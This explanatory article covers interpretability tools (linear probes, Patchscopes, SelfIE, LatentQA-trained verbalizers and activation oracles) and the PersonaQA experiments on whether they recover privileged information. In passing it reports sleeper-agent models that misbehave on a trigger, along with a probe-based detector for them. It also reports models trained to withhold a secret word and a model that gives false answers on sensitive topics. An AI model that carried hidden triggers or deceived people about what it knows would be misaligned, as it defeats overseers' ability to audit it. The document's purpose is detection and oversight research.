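# Linear probes and activation verbalizers: recovering what a language model encodes

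## How probes and verbalizers read a model's activations

Before a language model produces any output, it converts text into long lists of numbers called activations, which can encode facts that never appear in its output. Linear probes and activation verbalizers are two kinds of tool for recovering these facts. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen label from the activations. An activation verbalizer is a second language model that takes the activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. Both come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

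Asking a model is often the simplest way to find out what it encodes, but this fails when the model has been trained to withhold the answer. For example, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studied models that give a player hints about a secret word but never write the word itself. Even without such training, a model's written explanation of an answer is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced it. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) gives this as a reason to read the model's activations directly.

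### Activations

The model under study is the target model. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, a small network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they received instead of overwriting it. With h^ℓ for the vectors after layer ℓ, one layer computes:

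ĥ^ℓ = Attention^ℓ(h^(ℓ−1)) + h^(ℓ−1)

h^ℓ = MLP^ℓ(ĥ^ℓ) + ĥ^ℓ

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 activations. Because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, the last token's activation can hold a good deal of information about the whole prompt.

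An activation can also hold information that is nowhere in the prompt. Suppose the target model's training included many biographies of an invented man, Mohammad Aziz, whose favorite sport is cricket. The model is then given the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz". Its activations at some layer may encode cricket, even though the prompt never mentions sport and the next word may have nothing to do with it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) built experiments on prompts of exactly this form in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

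### The linear probe

To look for cricket with a probe, a researcher needs a list of candidate sports and a set of people whose favorite sport is already on record. The researcher runs the target model on each person's prompt, saves the activation at the same token and layer every time, and fits a classifier to the results. The standard choice is multinomial logistic regression:

p(y = k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_k

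Here h is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and y is the label, which takes one of K values. For each label, the matrix W has a row of d weights and b has a constant. To score label k, the probe multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in row k, adds up the products and adds the constant b_k. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives K positive probabilities that sum to one. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. It is called linear because each score is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant.

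A toy case fits on paper. Let the activation have two entries and let the labels be cricket and tennis. Say the cricket row of W is (1.5, −0.5) with constant 0, and the tennis row is (−0.5, 1) with constant 0.5. For the activation h = (2, 1), the scores are:

- cricket: 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 2.5
- tennis: −0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The softmax gives cricket a probability of e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.88, and tennis 0.12. For the activation (0, 1), the probabilities are 0.12 for cricket and 0.88 for tennis. The two labels are equally likely along the straight line 2h₁ − 1.5h₂ = 0.5, and training can only move and tilt that line.

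Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(correct label). If the correct label for (2, 1) is cricket, the loss is only 0.13. If it is tennis, the loss is 2.13, and gradient descent shifts the tennis row toward this activation and the cricket row away from it. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of tennis from 0.12 to 0.28. Training repeats such steps over all the labeled examples, while the target model stays fixed.

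Real probes have far more adjustable numbers than this one. Li and colleagues read the last token's activation at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and gave each probe up to ten labels. A ten-label probe has ten rows of 4,096 weights plus ten constants, or 40,970 adjustable numbers, and they fitted these on 160 people. With so many weights and so few people, a probe can match its training labels almost perfectly by fitting coincidences in those 160 activations. Li and colleagues therefore penalized large weights and, more importantly, scored the probe on 40 people not used in training. Only accuracy on such held-out cases is evidence that the activations encode the label in a way that generalizes across people.

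That accuracy then has to be compared with chance. With ten equally common labels, guessing is right one time in ten. If 60 percent of the people like cricket, a probe that always answers "cricket" scores 60 percent without using the activations, so a useful probe has to beat the share of the most common label. Small test sets make the comparison less reliable. On 40 cases with ten equally likely labels, guessing gets four right on average but seven or more about one time in ten, so an accuracy of 0.18, or seven right, is weak evidence that the probe does better than chance.

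For yes-or-no labels, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, regardless of the cutoff for a "yes".

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that the detector had an AUROC above 0.99. They fitted it without logistic regression, by averaging the activations for prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracting the average for prompts in which it answers no. The detector scores each new activation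 by its dot product with this difference. The fitting prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

By the mid-2010s, researchers were already using probes to test whether a layer's activations revealed syntactic categories or sentence length. Barez and colleagues still count probes among the most widely used tools for analyzing neural networks, but caution that a model may encode a property and never use it. A more practical limitation is that someone has to write the labels before training a probe, so researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of.

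### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Two methods from early 2024 get around the list of labels by using a language model as the reader. Neither requires any training when the reader is the target model itself. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, reasoned that a model which already writes fluent text might put its own activations into words, given the right prompt. For the favorite-sport question the procedure goes like this:

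1. Run the target model on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and save the last token's activation at some layer, say layer 15.
2. If the verbalizer is a different model, convert the saved vector to that model's format with a learned linear map and a constant. If it is the same model, leave the vector alone.
3. Run the verbalizer on a second prompt, the interpretation prompt, which here is "The favorite sport of x".
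4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the activation of "x" with the saved one, let the computation continue from there, and have the verbalizer write up to 20 tokens.

The answer counts as correct if "cricket" appears in those 20 tokens. The verbalizer never receives the words "My name is Mohammad Aziz", only a single vector from the first prompt. Several older techniques are special cases of this method. For example, the logit lens (2020) amounts to inserting an intermediate activation at the last layer and reading off the next token.

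Step 4 does not specify the layer of the verbalizer at which to insert the vector. The verbalizer may decode a vector from layer 15 when it is inserted at layer 10 but produce nonsense when it is inserted at layer 2, and there is no reliable way to tell beforehand. Ghandeharioun and colleagues try every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this yields 32 outputs for each saved activation, and they count the question as answered if any output contains the right answer. They use this standard because they want to show that some further computation *can* extract the information from the activation. One success is enough to show that, and a failure at layer 2 is weak evidence about what the vector contains.

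Counting a case as correct when any of 32 outputs names the answer is generous. If each output independently had a 1 percent chance of naming the right sport by luck, at least one would do so in more than a quarter of cases. Li and colleagues checked how much this matters on invented people whose attributes they had shuffled, so that names no longer hinted at the answers. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on favorite sport and 0.27 on favorite board game. They then prompted an ordinary model 32 times with different random seeds and no activations, and it scored 0.19 on both under the same rule. Most of the apparent success on those two attributes could be luck over many attempts.

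The same rule affects the original comparison with probes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using twelve kinds of factual and commonsense question. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of them and significantly less accurate on one. Some of the gaps were very large. On naming a company's chief executive, Patchscopes averaged 47.8 percent and the probe 5.0 percent. But Patchscopes was allowed one attempt per layer, while the probe was allowed only one in total. The probe also had very little training data, with fewer than 40 examples in half of the tasks, and it could choose only among answers that occurred in that data. Because chief executives seldom run two companies, the correct name for most held-out companies would not have been among the probe's options. The result is good evidence that open-ended reading is useful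 when there are many possible answers and few labeled examples. It is much weaker evidence about which method recovers more information from an activation under fair conditions.

SelfIE does nearly the same thing with a more general question. Chen and colleagues noticed that models readily summarize or repeat a message, so they put the activation where the message would be. Their interpretation prompt contains a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". In most of their experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used five copies of the placeholder and overwrote them all with the saved activation at layer 3. To ask about Aziz's sport, one would replace the request to repeat with that question.

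Free text brings a problem of its own, since a language model that has started a sentence tends to carry on. If the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained the whole statement, or only Mount Everest, with the verbalizer filling in the rest. SelfIE gives every token in the readout a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, activation) − P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

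A token scores near zero if it would have been just as likely without the activation. "Everest" should score high, while "attraction" should probably score low because the words before it already make it fairly predictable.

Chen and colleagues also compared SelfIE with linear probes, using descriptions of scenes from text-based games. The task was to pick the true statement from a true and a false one about the state of an object, so guessing would be right half the time. SelfIE was right in roughly 60 to 80 percent of cases, with better results from later layers. That is about as good as a linear probe fitted on 100 labeled examples. The score is respectable for a method with no training, but it falls well short of a complete readout.

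### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Both of these methods give a model a kind of input that it doesn't receive in normal use, such as a vector from layer 15 of one text inserted into the early layers of another. Barez and colleagues call this the main limitation of Patchscopes, because the foreign vector can push the verbalizer outside the conditions it was trained for and distort its interpretation. The results can be fragile in practice. When Li and colleagues reran their Patchscopes evaluation with the inputs processed in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, average accuracy over six factual tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

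In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), requires a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. A commercial language model writes the dataset's text. In one example, the prompt instructs the assistant to use a tone of "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The paired question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a self-assured sense of victory. Most of the 16,732 examples are about an assistant's manner, persona or goals.

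During training, the target model processes the prompt, and LIT saves the layer-15 activations of every token. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives these activations at its first layer, along with the question as ordinary text, and produces an answer. Training adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make the correct answer more probable and leaves the target model unchanged. Afterwards, one can ask about things that were not in the dataset. For Aziz, the verbalizer would receive the layer-15 activations of every token in "My name is Mohammad Aziz" along with "The favorite sport of x", and would write an answer. LIT does not search over layers, so it produces only one answer per question.

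It also receives much more input than Patchscopes, including the activations of the tokens that spell out the name. Comparisons between the two should account for that and for the number of attempts. It also matters that the verbalizer is a copy of the model it reads. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on six factual tasks ranged from 0 to 0.20, while a Llama verbalizer reading Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84. They say better training might close the gap.

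Current verbalizers grew out of this work. Karvonen and colleagues build directly on LIT by training activation oracles on a much wider mix of tasks, and they treat Patchscopes as an untrained oracle. Natural language autoencoders add a second model, whose task is to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

### Fixed labels and free text

A probe can return only the labels its builder gave it. If the list contains cricket, tennis and hockey and the person's favorite is chess, the three probabilities still sum to one and the probe still picks one of the three. At best, the probabilities are nearly even, which hints that something is wrong. A verbalizer can output "chess", or describe something nobody thought to ask about, which is a large advantage when exploring an unfamiliar model.

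A verbalizer can also write things that have no basis in the activation. Li and colleagues gave a LIT verbalizer the activations from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When they asked neutrally for the official currency, it answered with the New Zealand dollar. When they added to the question that the currency must be the shekel, it answered that it was the shekel. A probe takes no question, so its output can't be affected by a question's wording.

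The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to spot, because it often produces correct answers. Suppose the verbalizer recovers only the name Mohammad Aziz from the activation. It may well answer "cricket" even if the target model's activation contained nothing about sport, because it has learned to associate the name with Pakistan and Pakistan with cricket. When they introduced Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues noted that the computation after the insertion can add information, so the activation may not have contained everything in a correct readout. A linear probe starts with no knowledge of names or sports, so any link it makes between them, sound or spurious, comes from the activations and labels of the 160 people in its training set.

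## When information counts as privileged

A verbalizer that correctly answers "cricket" for Mohammad Aziz may have gotten the answer from the target model's activations or guessed it from the name. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues call information about a model privileged when someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access (sending the model prompts and reading its outputs).

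The term comes from philosophy. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, examined the common view that people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings is in principle superior to anyone else's. Alston pointed out that "superior" could mean that people can't be wrong about their own mental states (infallibility), that nobody could ever have grounds for doubting what they believe about them (indubitability), or that nobody else could show that they are mistaken (incorrigibility). Verbalizers have none of these advantages, since they are often wrong. Li and colleagues' version keeps only the contrast between an inside view and an outside one, and the inside view belongs to a researcher who can look inside the model, not to the model itself.

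Other AI researchers use "privileged access" in a sense closer to Alston's, to mean a model's advantage over other models in explaining itself. They usually test for it by training the target model and a different model on identical data about the target, then checking whether the target predicts itself better. The evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports an advantage for self-explanation on three kinds of task, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B when they predict their own behavior. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, no better than another model's. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal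 nor reliable.

That is a separate question from the one Li and colleagues ask. A verbalizer unrelated to the target model could, in principle, read privileged information from the target's activations, while a copy of the target can often reproduce its answers from the text alone.

### Three sources of a correct readout

A correct readout can draw on the input text, the verbalizer's own knowledge, and information the target model added while processing the text. Only the last of these can be privileged.

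For the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz", a readout that mentions someone called Mohammad only repeats the input, and "Pakistan" could be a guess from the name. But suppose the biographies the target model was trained on place this Aziz in France. If the verbalizer outputs "France", the name and general knowledge don't explain it well, so unless the output was a chance match, the target model added the information.

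A verbalizer's answers often draw on both the input text and its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which a verbalizer reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from the reconstruction. Because the verbalizer is using the activation, its answers should get worse without it. Running a verbalizer with no activations therefore identifies only the answers it can produce from its own knowledge and the question. Detecting text inversion requires a baseline that receives the text, or a task on which the text doesn't help. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that evaluations of activation oracles include both a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

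### Applying the definition

Facts stated in the prompt are not privileged, because anyone with the prompt can read them. However, reading the prompt does not reveal whether the target model still encodes those facts at layer 15. Li and colleagues accept that a benchmark made of such facts can show whether a model discards information about its input while processing it.

The source of a readout is harder to identify when both models know the fact. If the prompt mentions New Zealand and the readout is "New Zealand dollar", the target model may well have added the currency to its activations, but the verbalizer could also have supplied it. The currency isn't privileged, because an ordinary prompt would elicit it, and the correct readout is poor evidence about the target model either way.

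*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier post on the same work, describes this problem in a more serious setting. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has accurate information about politically sensitive topics but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen3 with the same information, so its reports that the target model was hiding information about Falun Gong could have come from the activations or from its own training. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and gave more detail on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes did better without activations than with them. The test used only three sensitive prompts, but it shows that a model can appear to uncover hidden knowledge without needing activations.

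Facts found only in the target model's training data avoid this problem, because the verbalizer can't supply them and the prompt doesn't contain them. Li and colleagues invented people for their PersonaQA experiment for this reason. But on a literal reading of the definition, many of these facts are not privileged, because black-box access is enough to recover them. To check that the target model had learned about one set of invented people, Li and colleagues gave it a person's name followed by an opening such as "is from" or "likes to" and let it finish the sentence. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 92 percent depending on the attribute, while a model without the training scored zero.

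The experiment makes more sense if we define privileged information more narrowly, relative to the particular text that produced the activation. "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't contain a favorite sport, and the verbalizer can't send the target model a different prompt. If the verbalizer can't guess the sport, a correct readout has to come from the activation. This standard is weaker than the one Li and colleagues state, but it is the one that an input-only baseline can test. Meeting it is also weaker evidence of practical value, because when a model will answer a question truthfully, asking is much easier than reading its activations.

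Models that withhold an answer come closer to meeting the literal definition. The secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues studied don't reveal the word when asked directly, although a good guesser could probably work it out from enough of their hints. Information can also stop being privileged once the model writes it down. Bauer and colleagues wrote training questions about what a model would go on to write in its reasoning, and tried to choose ones that the earlier text didn't answer. Someone reading the activations might learn the answers before they appear in the text.

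### The input-only baseline

Before using invented people, Li and colleagues examined feature extraction, a benchmark that earlier work had used to evaluate both Patchscopes and LIT. It pairs snippets of text with questions about something they mention. For the snippet "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," the verbalizer has to complete "The official currency of x".

Their input-only baseline was the same model that served as target and verbalizer. It received the snippet and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. If the questions required privileged information, it should have done worse than the verbalizers. These are the accuracies, with the verbalizers' scores averaged over activations from layers 1 to 15:

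| Question | Examples | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: input only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
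| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the baseline tied with LIT on Llama 3.1 8B and beat it on Ministral 8B. Patchscopes did far worse on both models, even with an attempt at every layer of the verbalizer.

On Llama, LIT and the baseline tie when every category has equal weight, but LIT leads by 0.71 to 0.66 when every example does. LIT beat the baseline by 7 and 8 points on the two questions about athletes, which account for two-thirds of the examples, and both differences are statistically significant. On Ministral, the baseline leads under either weighting. LIT's advantage on Llama could mean that the target model had added something useful about the athletes, but the scoring rule could also explain it.

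As in the original Patchscopes tests, the right answer has to appear within the first 20 tokens of output, which penalizes wordy models. An ordinary chat model may restate the question, mention the athlete's team and not reach "basketball" until the 25th token. LIT's training on question-answer pairs teaches it to answer directly. Li and colleagues therefore think the rule understates what a model can do with text alone.

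The rule can also give credit to answers that make no sense. For a snippet about game controllers, one Patchscopes output begins "The company which developed 4 Pro is a Sony exclusive." It would earn full credit because it contains "Sony". Small differences between methods under this rule therefore don't mean much. More importantly, text alone accounts for most of the accuracy LIT achieves, and often all of it.

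### Answering from rebuilt text

The input-only baseline leaves a gap in the argument. It receives the snippet, whereas a verbalizer receives only activations. The snippet might be enough to answer the question and still be impossible to recover from what the verbalizer gets. Li and colleagues tested this with inversion, in three steps:

1. Train a model, the inverter, to reconstruct text from its layer-15 activations. Its training data came from a collection of 8.8 million passages, separate from the benchmark.
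2. Run the inverter on activations from the benchmark's snippets.
3. Give the rebuilt text and the question to a model that receives no activations, and score its answer under the same 20-token rule.

They measured the quality of the rebuilt text with BLEU, a score from machine translation research that counts the word sequences two texts share:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the rebuilt text that also occur in the original, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the original. B lowers the score of a rebuilt text that is shorter than the original. It equals e^(1 − r/c) for such a text, where r is the original's length and c is the rebuilt text's length, and 1 otherwise. Identical texts of four or more words score 100.

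In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original text is "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." and the reconstruction is "released in the United States on September 23, 2003." Both have 11 words, counting punctuation marks as words. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 9/11, 7/10, 5/9 and 3/8, and the brevity penalty B is 1, so the BLEU score is about 59. The score is fairly high despite the wrong month and day because BLEU measures overlap in wording. A reconstruction can therefore score well even if it loses the detail needed to answer a question.

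This hardly matters when the activations of every token are available, as they are to LIT. The rebuilt text scored 95.5 for Llama and 95.9 for Ministral, so it matched the original nearly word for word. Given Llama's rebuilt text, an ordinary Llama matched or exceeded LIT on four of the six questions. It fell short on the same two questions about athletes, scoring 0.58 against 0.66 for position and 0.76 against 0.84 for sport. Its scores were almost identical to those of the baseline given the original text, as expected from such accurate reconstructions.

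Patchscopes receives a single activation, which preserves much less of the wording. The better inverter, a small Google model called T5-Base, scored only 13.3 on Llama's activations. Its output usually kept a sentence's structure but changed the names, turning "Pizza Hut Park" into "the Emirates Stadium". Even so, an ordinary Llama answered 44 percent of the currency questions from this text, while Patchscopes answered 31 percent. Llama also did better on products and slightly better on food. Patchscopes was well ahead on the other three questions, including constellations, where it scored 0.28 against 0.05.

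Some of that lead probably comes from Patchscopes' 32 attempts per activation. When Li and colleagues allowed only one attempt, inserting the layer-15 activation at the verbalizer's first layer, Patchscopes' scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.16. The text from T5-Base then did better on every question except constellations, where the two scored almost the same. That comparison may underestimate Patchscopes, because the first layer could be a bad place to insert a vector from layer 15. Text inversion may well explain LIT's results on this benchmark, but it explains Patchscopes' results less completely.

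Feature extraction therefore can't establish that a verbalizer conveys privileged information, because a verbalizer could score well by recovering the snippet and answering from its own knowledge. But neither test shows that LIT works this way. Li and colleagues trained their inverter to rebuild text, while LIT was trained to answer questions correctly. LIT might instead read facts that the target model had added, and its score on this benchmark would look the same.

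Some newer evaluations have the same limitation by design. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a verbalizer to reconstruct the source text and uses another language model to score the results against that text, so "faithful" means faithful to the input. This score helps measure how much of the input an activation preserves, but not what the target model added.

### When the text can't explain the answer

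Researchers can look for privileged information by finding questions that a verbalizer answers better than a baseline given the full text. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when asked the same question with the full text. With only the final token's activation, the oracle averaged 1.26. The result suggests that the activations helped, but the oracle may also have had an advantage over ordinary Qwen because it was trained to answer questions about a model's state.

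A stronger test keeps the text and the verbalizer fixed and changes only the target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this by making three versions of each of four open models, with "moon", "ship" and "snow" as the secret words. They read the activations with natural language autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models, and did not train the autoencoders any further.

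The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words, and all three versions of the model received identical text. At the tokens of that text, 12 to 25 percent of the readouts included the version's own secret word, and at most 2.8 percent included another version's. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain why the readouts differed between versions, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. The information must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, at least relative to the input text, although most of the readouts didn't include the secret word.

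The comparison with other versions' words is essential because some words appear in readouts regardless of the target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar check to readouts of the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The readouts rarely contained words belonging to other models, except for "book" and "song". For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the readouts for versions with a different word. Without the check, a high success rate on "book" would have looked like evidence of privileged information.

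*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a negative result from a related test. Qwen3-32B received math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle read activations from short, neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same answer about whether information was missing for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. The gap wasn't even privileged information, since anyone with the full prompt could have noticed it.

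## The PersonaQA experiment and its revised result

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA to test verbalizers on facts that only the target model has learned. They first posted the results in September 2025, in a paper then titled *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, and in May 2026 revised it for the ICML machine learning conference. The three versions from 2025 report that linear probes recovered facts on which Patchscopes and LIT scored zero. The 2026 version reports broadly similar accuracy for all three methods.

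### Three sets of invented people

Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet invent 72 people, each with a country that suits the name. They gave each person a matching favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In this original dataset, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani, Kashmiri chai, classical music, cricket and Scrabble. A model with no training data about him could guess some of this from his name.

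PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names and shuffles the attributes among them. Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue, pisco sours, alternative rock, skiing and the board game Ticket to Ride, so his name is no longer a clue to his attributes. The attributes are still real, though, and some are more common than others, so a model can sometimes be right just by naming a popular sport.

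PersonaQA-Fantasy removes that possibility because its attributes are invented too. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria, listens to Melodic Fusion and plays Zephyrball. An ordinary language model would be unlikely to produce any of these answers.

The target models learned about the people by predicting the next token of ordinary prose. Claude and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in total, averaging 375 tokens each. One biography describes Thexyx Wyryx of Lumina, who plays Prismcourt on courts whose layout keeps changing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral on each dataset. Each copy trained ten times on the 500 texts about each person in its dataset.

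For the test, the target model receives only a sentence such as "My name is Gravos Brixuna". Li and colleagues kept this sentence out of the training texts to avoid favoring any of the methods. The rest of the procedure, including the 20-token rule and the averaging over layers 1 to 15, is the same as in feature extraction.

This design assumes that the target model retrieves a person's attributes when it processes the name. Training stores the fact that Brixuna plays Zephyrball in the model's weights, but nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" makes sports relevant. The model might retrieve the sport only when a later word does. In that case, the activations would contain no information about Zephyrball, and a verbalizer's failure to mention it would not be an error.

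### Correct answers from names

On the original dataset, LIT seemed to work well. With Llama as the target model, LIT named the right country for 72 percent of the people, compared with 36 percent for the input-only baseline, a model given the full text. With Ministral, LIT was right every time and the baseline was right 3 percent of the time. This 97-point gap made it seem that LIT must be reading something that wasn't in the text.

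The shuffled dataset shows otherwise. LIT's accuracy on country fell to 3 percent with Llama and 1 percent with Ministral, although these target models had processed just as many texts about each person. Li and colleagues then took the Llama target trained on the shuffled attributes and scored the readouts against the original labels, which that target had never learned:

| Attribute | LIT: labels the target learned | LIT: original labels | Patchscopes: labels the target learned | Patchscopes: original labels |
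|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Music genre | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

LIT gave the original country for 94 percent of the people and the country in the target's training data for 3 percent. For someone like Aziz, it would answer "Pakistan" even though the target had processed thousands of texts that placed him in France. LIT had to get the name from the activations, but it took nothing else from them and guessed the country from the name.

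LIT matched the original countries 94 percent of the time when it read a target that had learned the wrong ones, and 72 percent of the time when it read a target that had learned the right ones. If LIT's answers had come from the target's knowledge, the first rate should have been lower than the second. The gap is about 16 of the 72 people, too many to attribute to chance, and its cause isn't clear.

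The baseline did so badly because ordinary chat models often refused to guess a stranger's country or ran past the 20-token limit. Much of LIT's lead came from guessing based on the name. Li and colleagues conclude that beating an input-only baseline may not be enough to show that a verbalizer reads knowledge from activations. The baseline also has to fail because it lacks information, and many of its failures here had other causes.

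Li and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, scoring a target trained on the original attributes against the shuffled labels. Patchscopes got 0.22 on sport and 0.27 on board games, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 when the target had learned the shuffled labels. Training the target on the shuffled labels therefore made almost no difference to how often Patchscopes produced them, which fits the earlier finding that 32 attempts without any activations scored 0.19 on both attributes.

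### Facts the verbalizer never learned

Patchscopes, LIT and the input-only baseline all scored 0.00 on each of the six invented attributes. The results for Ministral were the same, except that one Patchscopes answer was marked correct because the label happened to occur inside a longer word. The sentence-completion test had confirmed that the target model had learned the facts. Li and colleagues concluded that verbalizers are limited to their own world knowledge.

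The zeros fit that conclusion, but they have other possible explanations. The target model may not have retrieved the attributes when it processed the name. Or it may have encoded them in a form that an ordinary Llama can't put into words, because the ordinary Llama's training never linked any activation pattern to a sport called Zephyrball.

In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues separately varied whether the target and the verbalizer had learned the shuffled facts. They gave the target a name from the shuffled dataset. They gave the verbalizer a list of other names with descriptions, followed by a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's activation with the target's activation from the same layer. Over the first ten layers, when the target had learned the shuffled facts but the verbalizer was an ordinary Llama, the verbalizer named the right attribute 2 to 3 percent of the time, no better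 than when the target was also an ordinary Llama. When both models had learned the facts, accuracy was between 19 and 35 percent.

The verbalizer's own training therefore mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues infer that the verbalizer supplied most or all of the knowledge, but their results table omits the most informative pair, a verbalizer that has learned the facts reading a target that hasn't. If that pair also scored about 30 percent, the target's knowledge would be irrelevant, but if it scored near zero, the verbalizer might need its training only to understand what the target had encoded.

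Another experiment in the 2026 version reversed the question. The target's prompt listed a shuffled person's attributes and ended with "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to complete "The person's name is x". One verbalizer had learned only the original dataset, so it had no knowledge connecting France, skiing and pisco sours with Mohammad Aziz. It never produced anyone's full name, but it got part of the name right in 1 to 4 percent of cases at layers 20 to 23 and in 14 percent at layers 30 and 31. When it read a target that had also learned only the original dataset, it scored zero throughout.

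The extra correct answers must have come from the target, which by layer 30 was about to output the first name. The verbalizer was closely related to the target, so it could finish the computation and output the name itself. Li and colleagues consider this weak evidence of access to privileged information. The logit lens would recover the same information more directly, and accuracy fell to zero when the target's prompt didn't end with "Their name is". Even so, a fact that the verbalizer had not learned reached its output through the activations, although that fact was the target's own next word.

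### Adding a linear probe

A linear probe can help explain why a verbalizer scores zero. If the probe also fails, the activation may not contain the fact, at least in a form that a weighted sum can recover. If the probe succeeds, the fact was available in the activation and the verbalizer failed to report it.

Training a probe requires many people with the same label, which a dataset of 72 varied people doesn't provide. Li and colleagues therefore made a larger version of PersonaQA-Fantasy with 200 people, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and at most ten labels per attribute. This version has roughly 16 texts about each person instead of 500. The texts were written to prompts such as a narrative for elementary school children or an interview with a lottery winner.

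The target model learned about all 200 people. For LIT, Li and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on the biographies and interviews of a subset of them, and then on the LatentQA examples as before. Its training therefore covered the invented countries, foods and sports, but not the test people. In the 2025 versions, Patchscopes used an ordinary Llama without this training.

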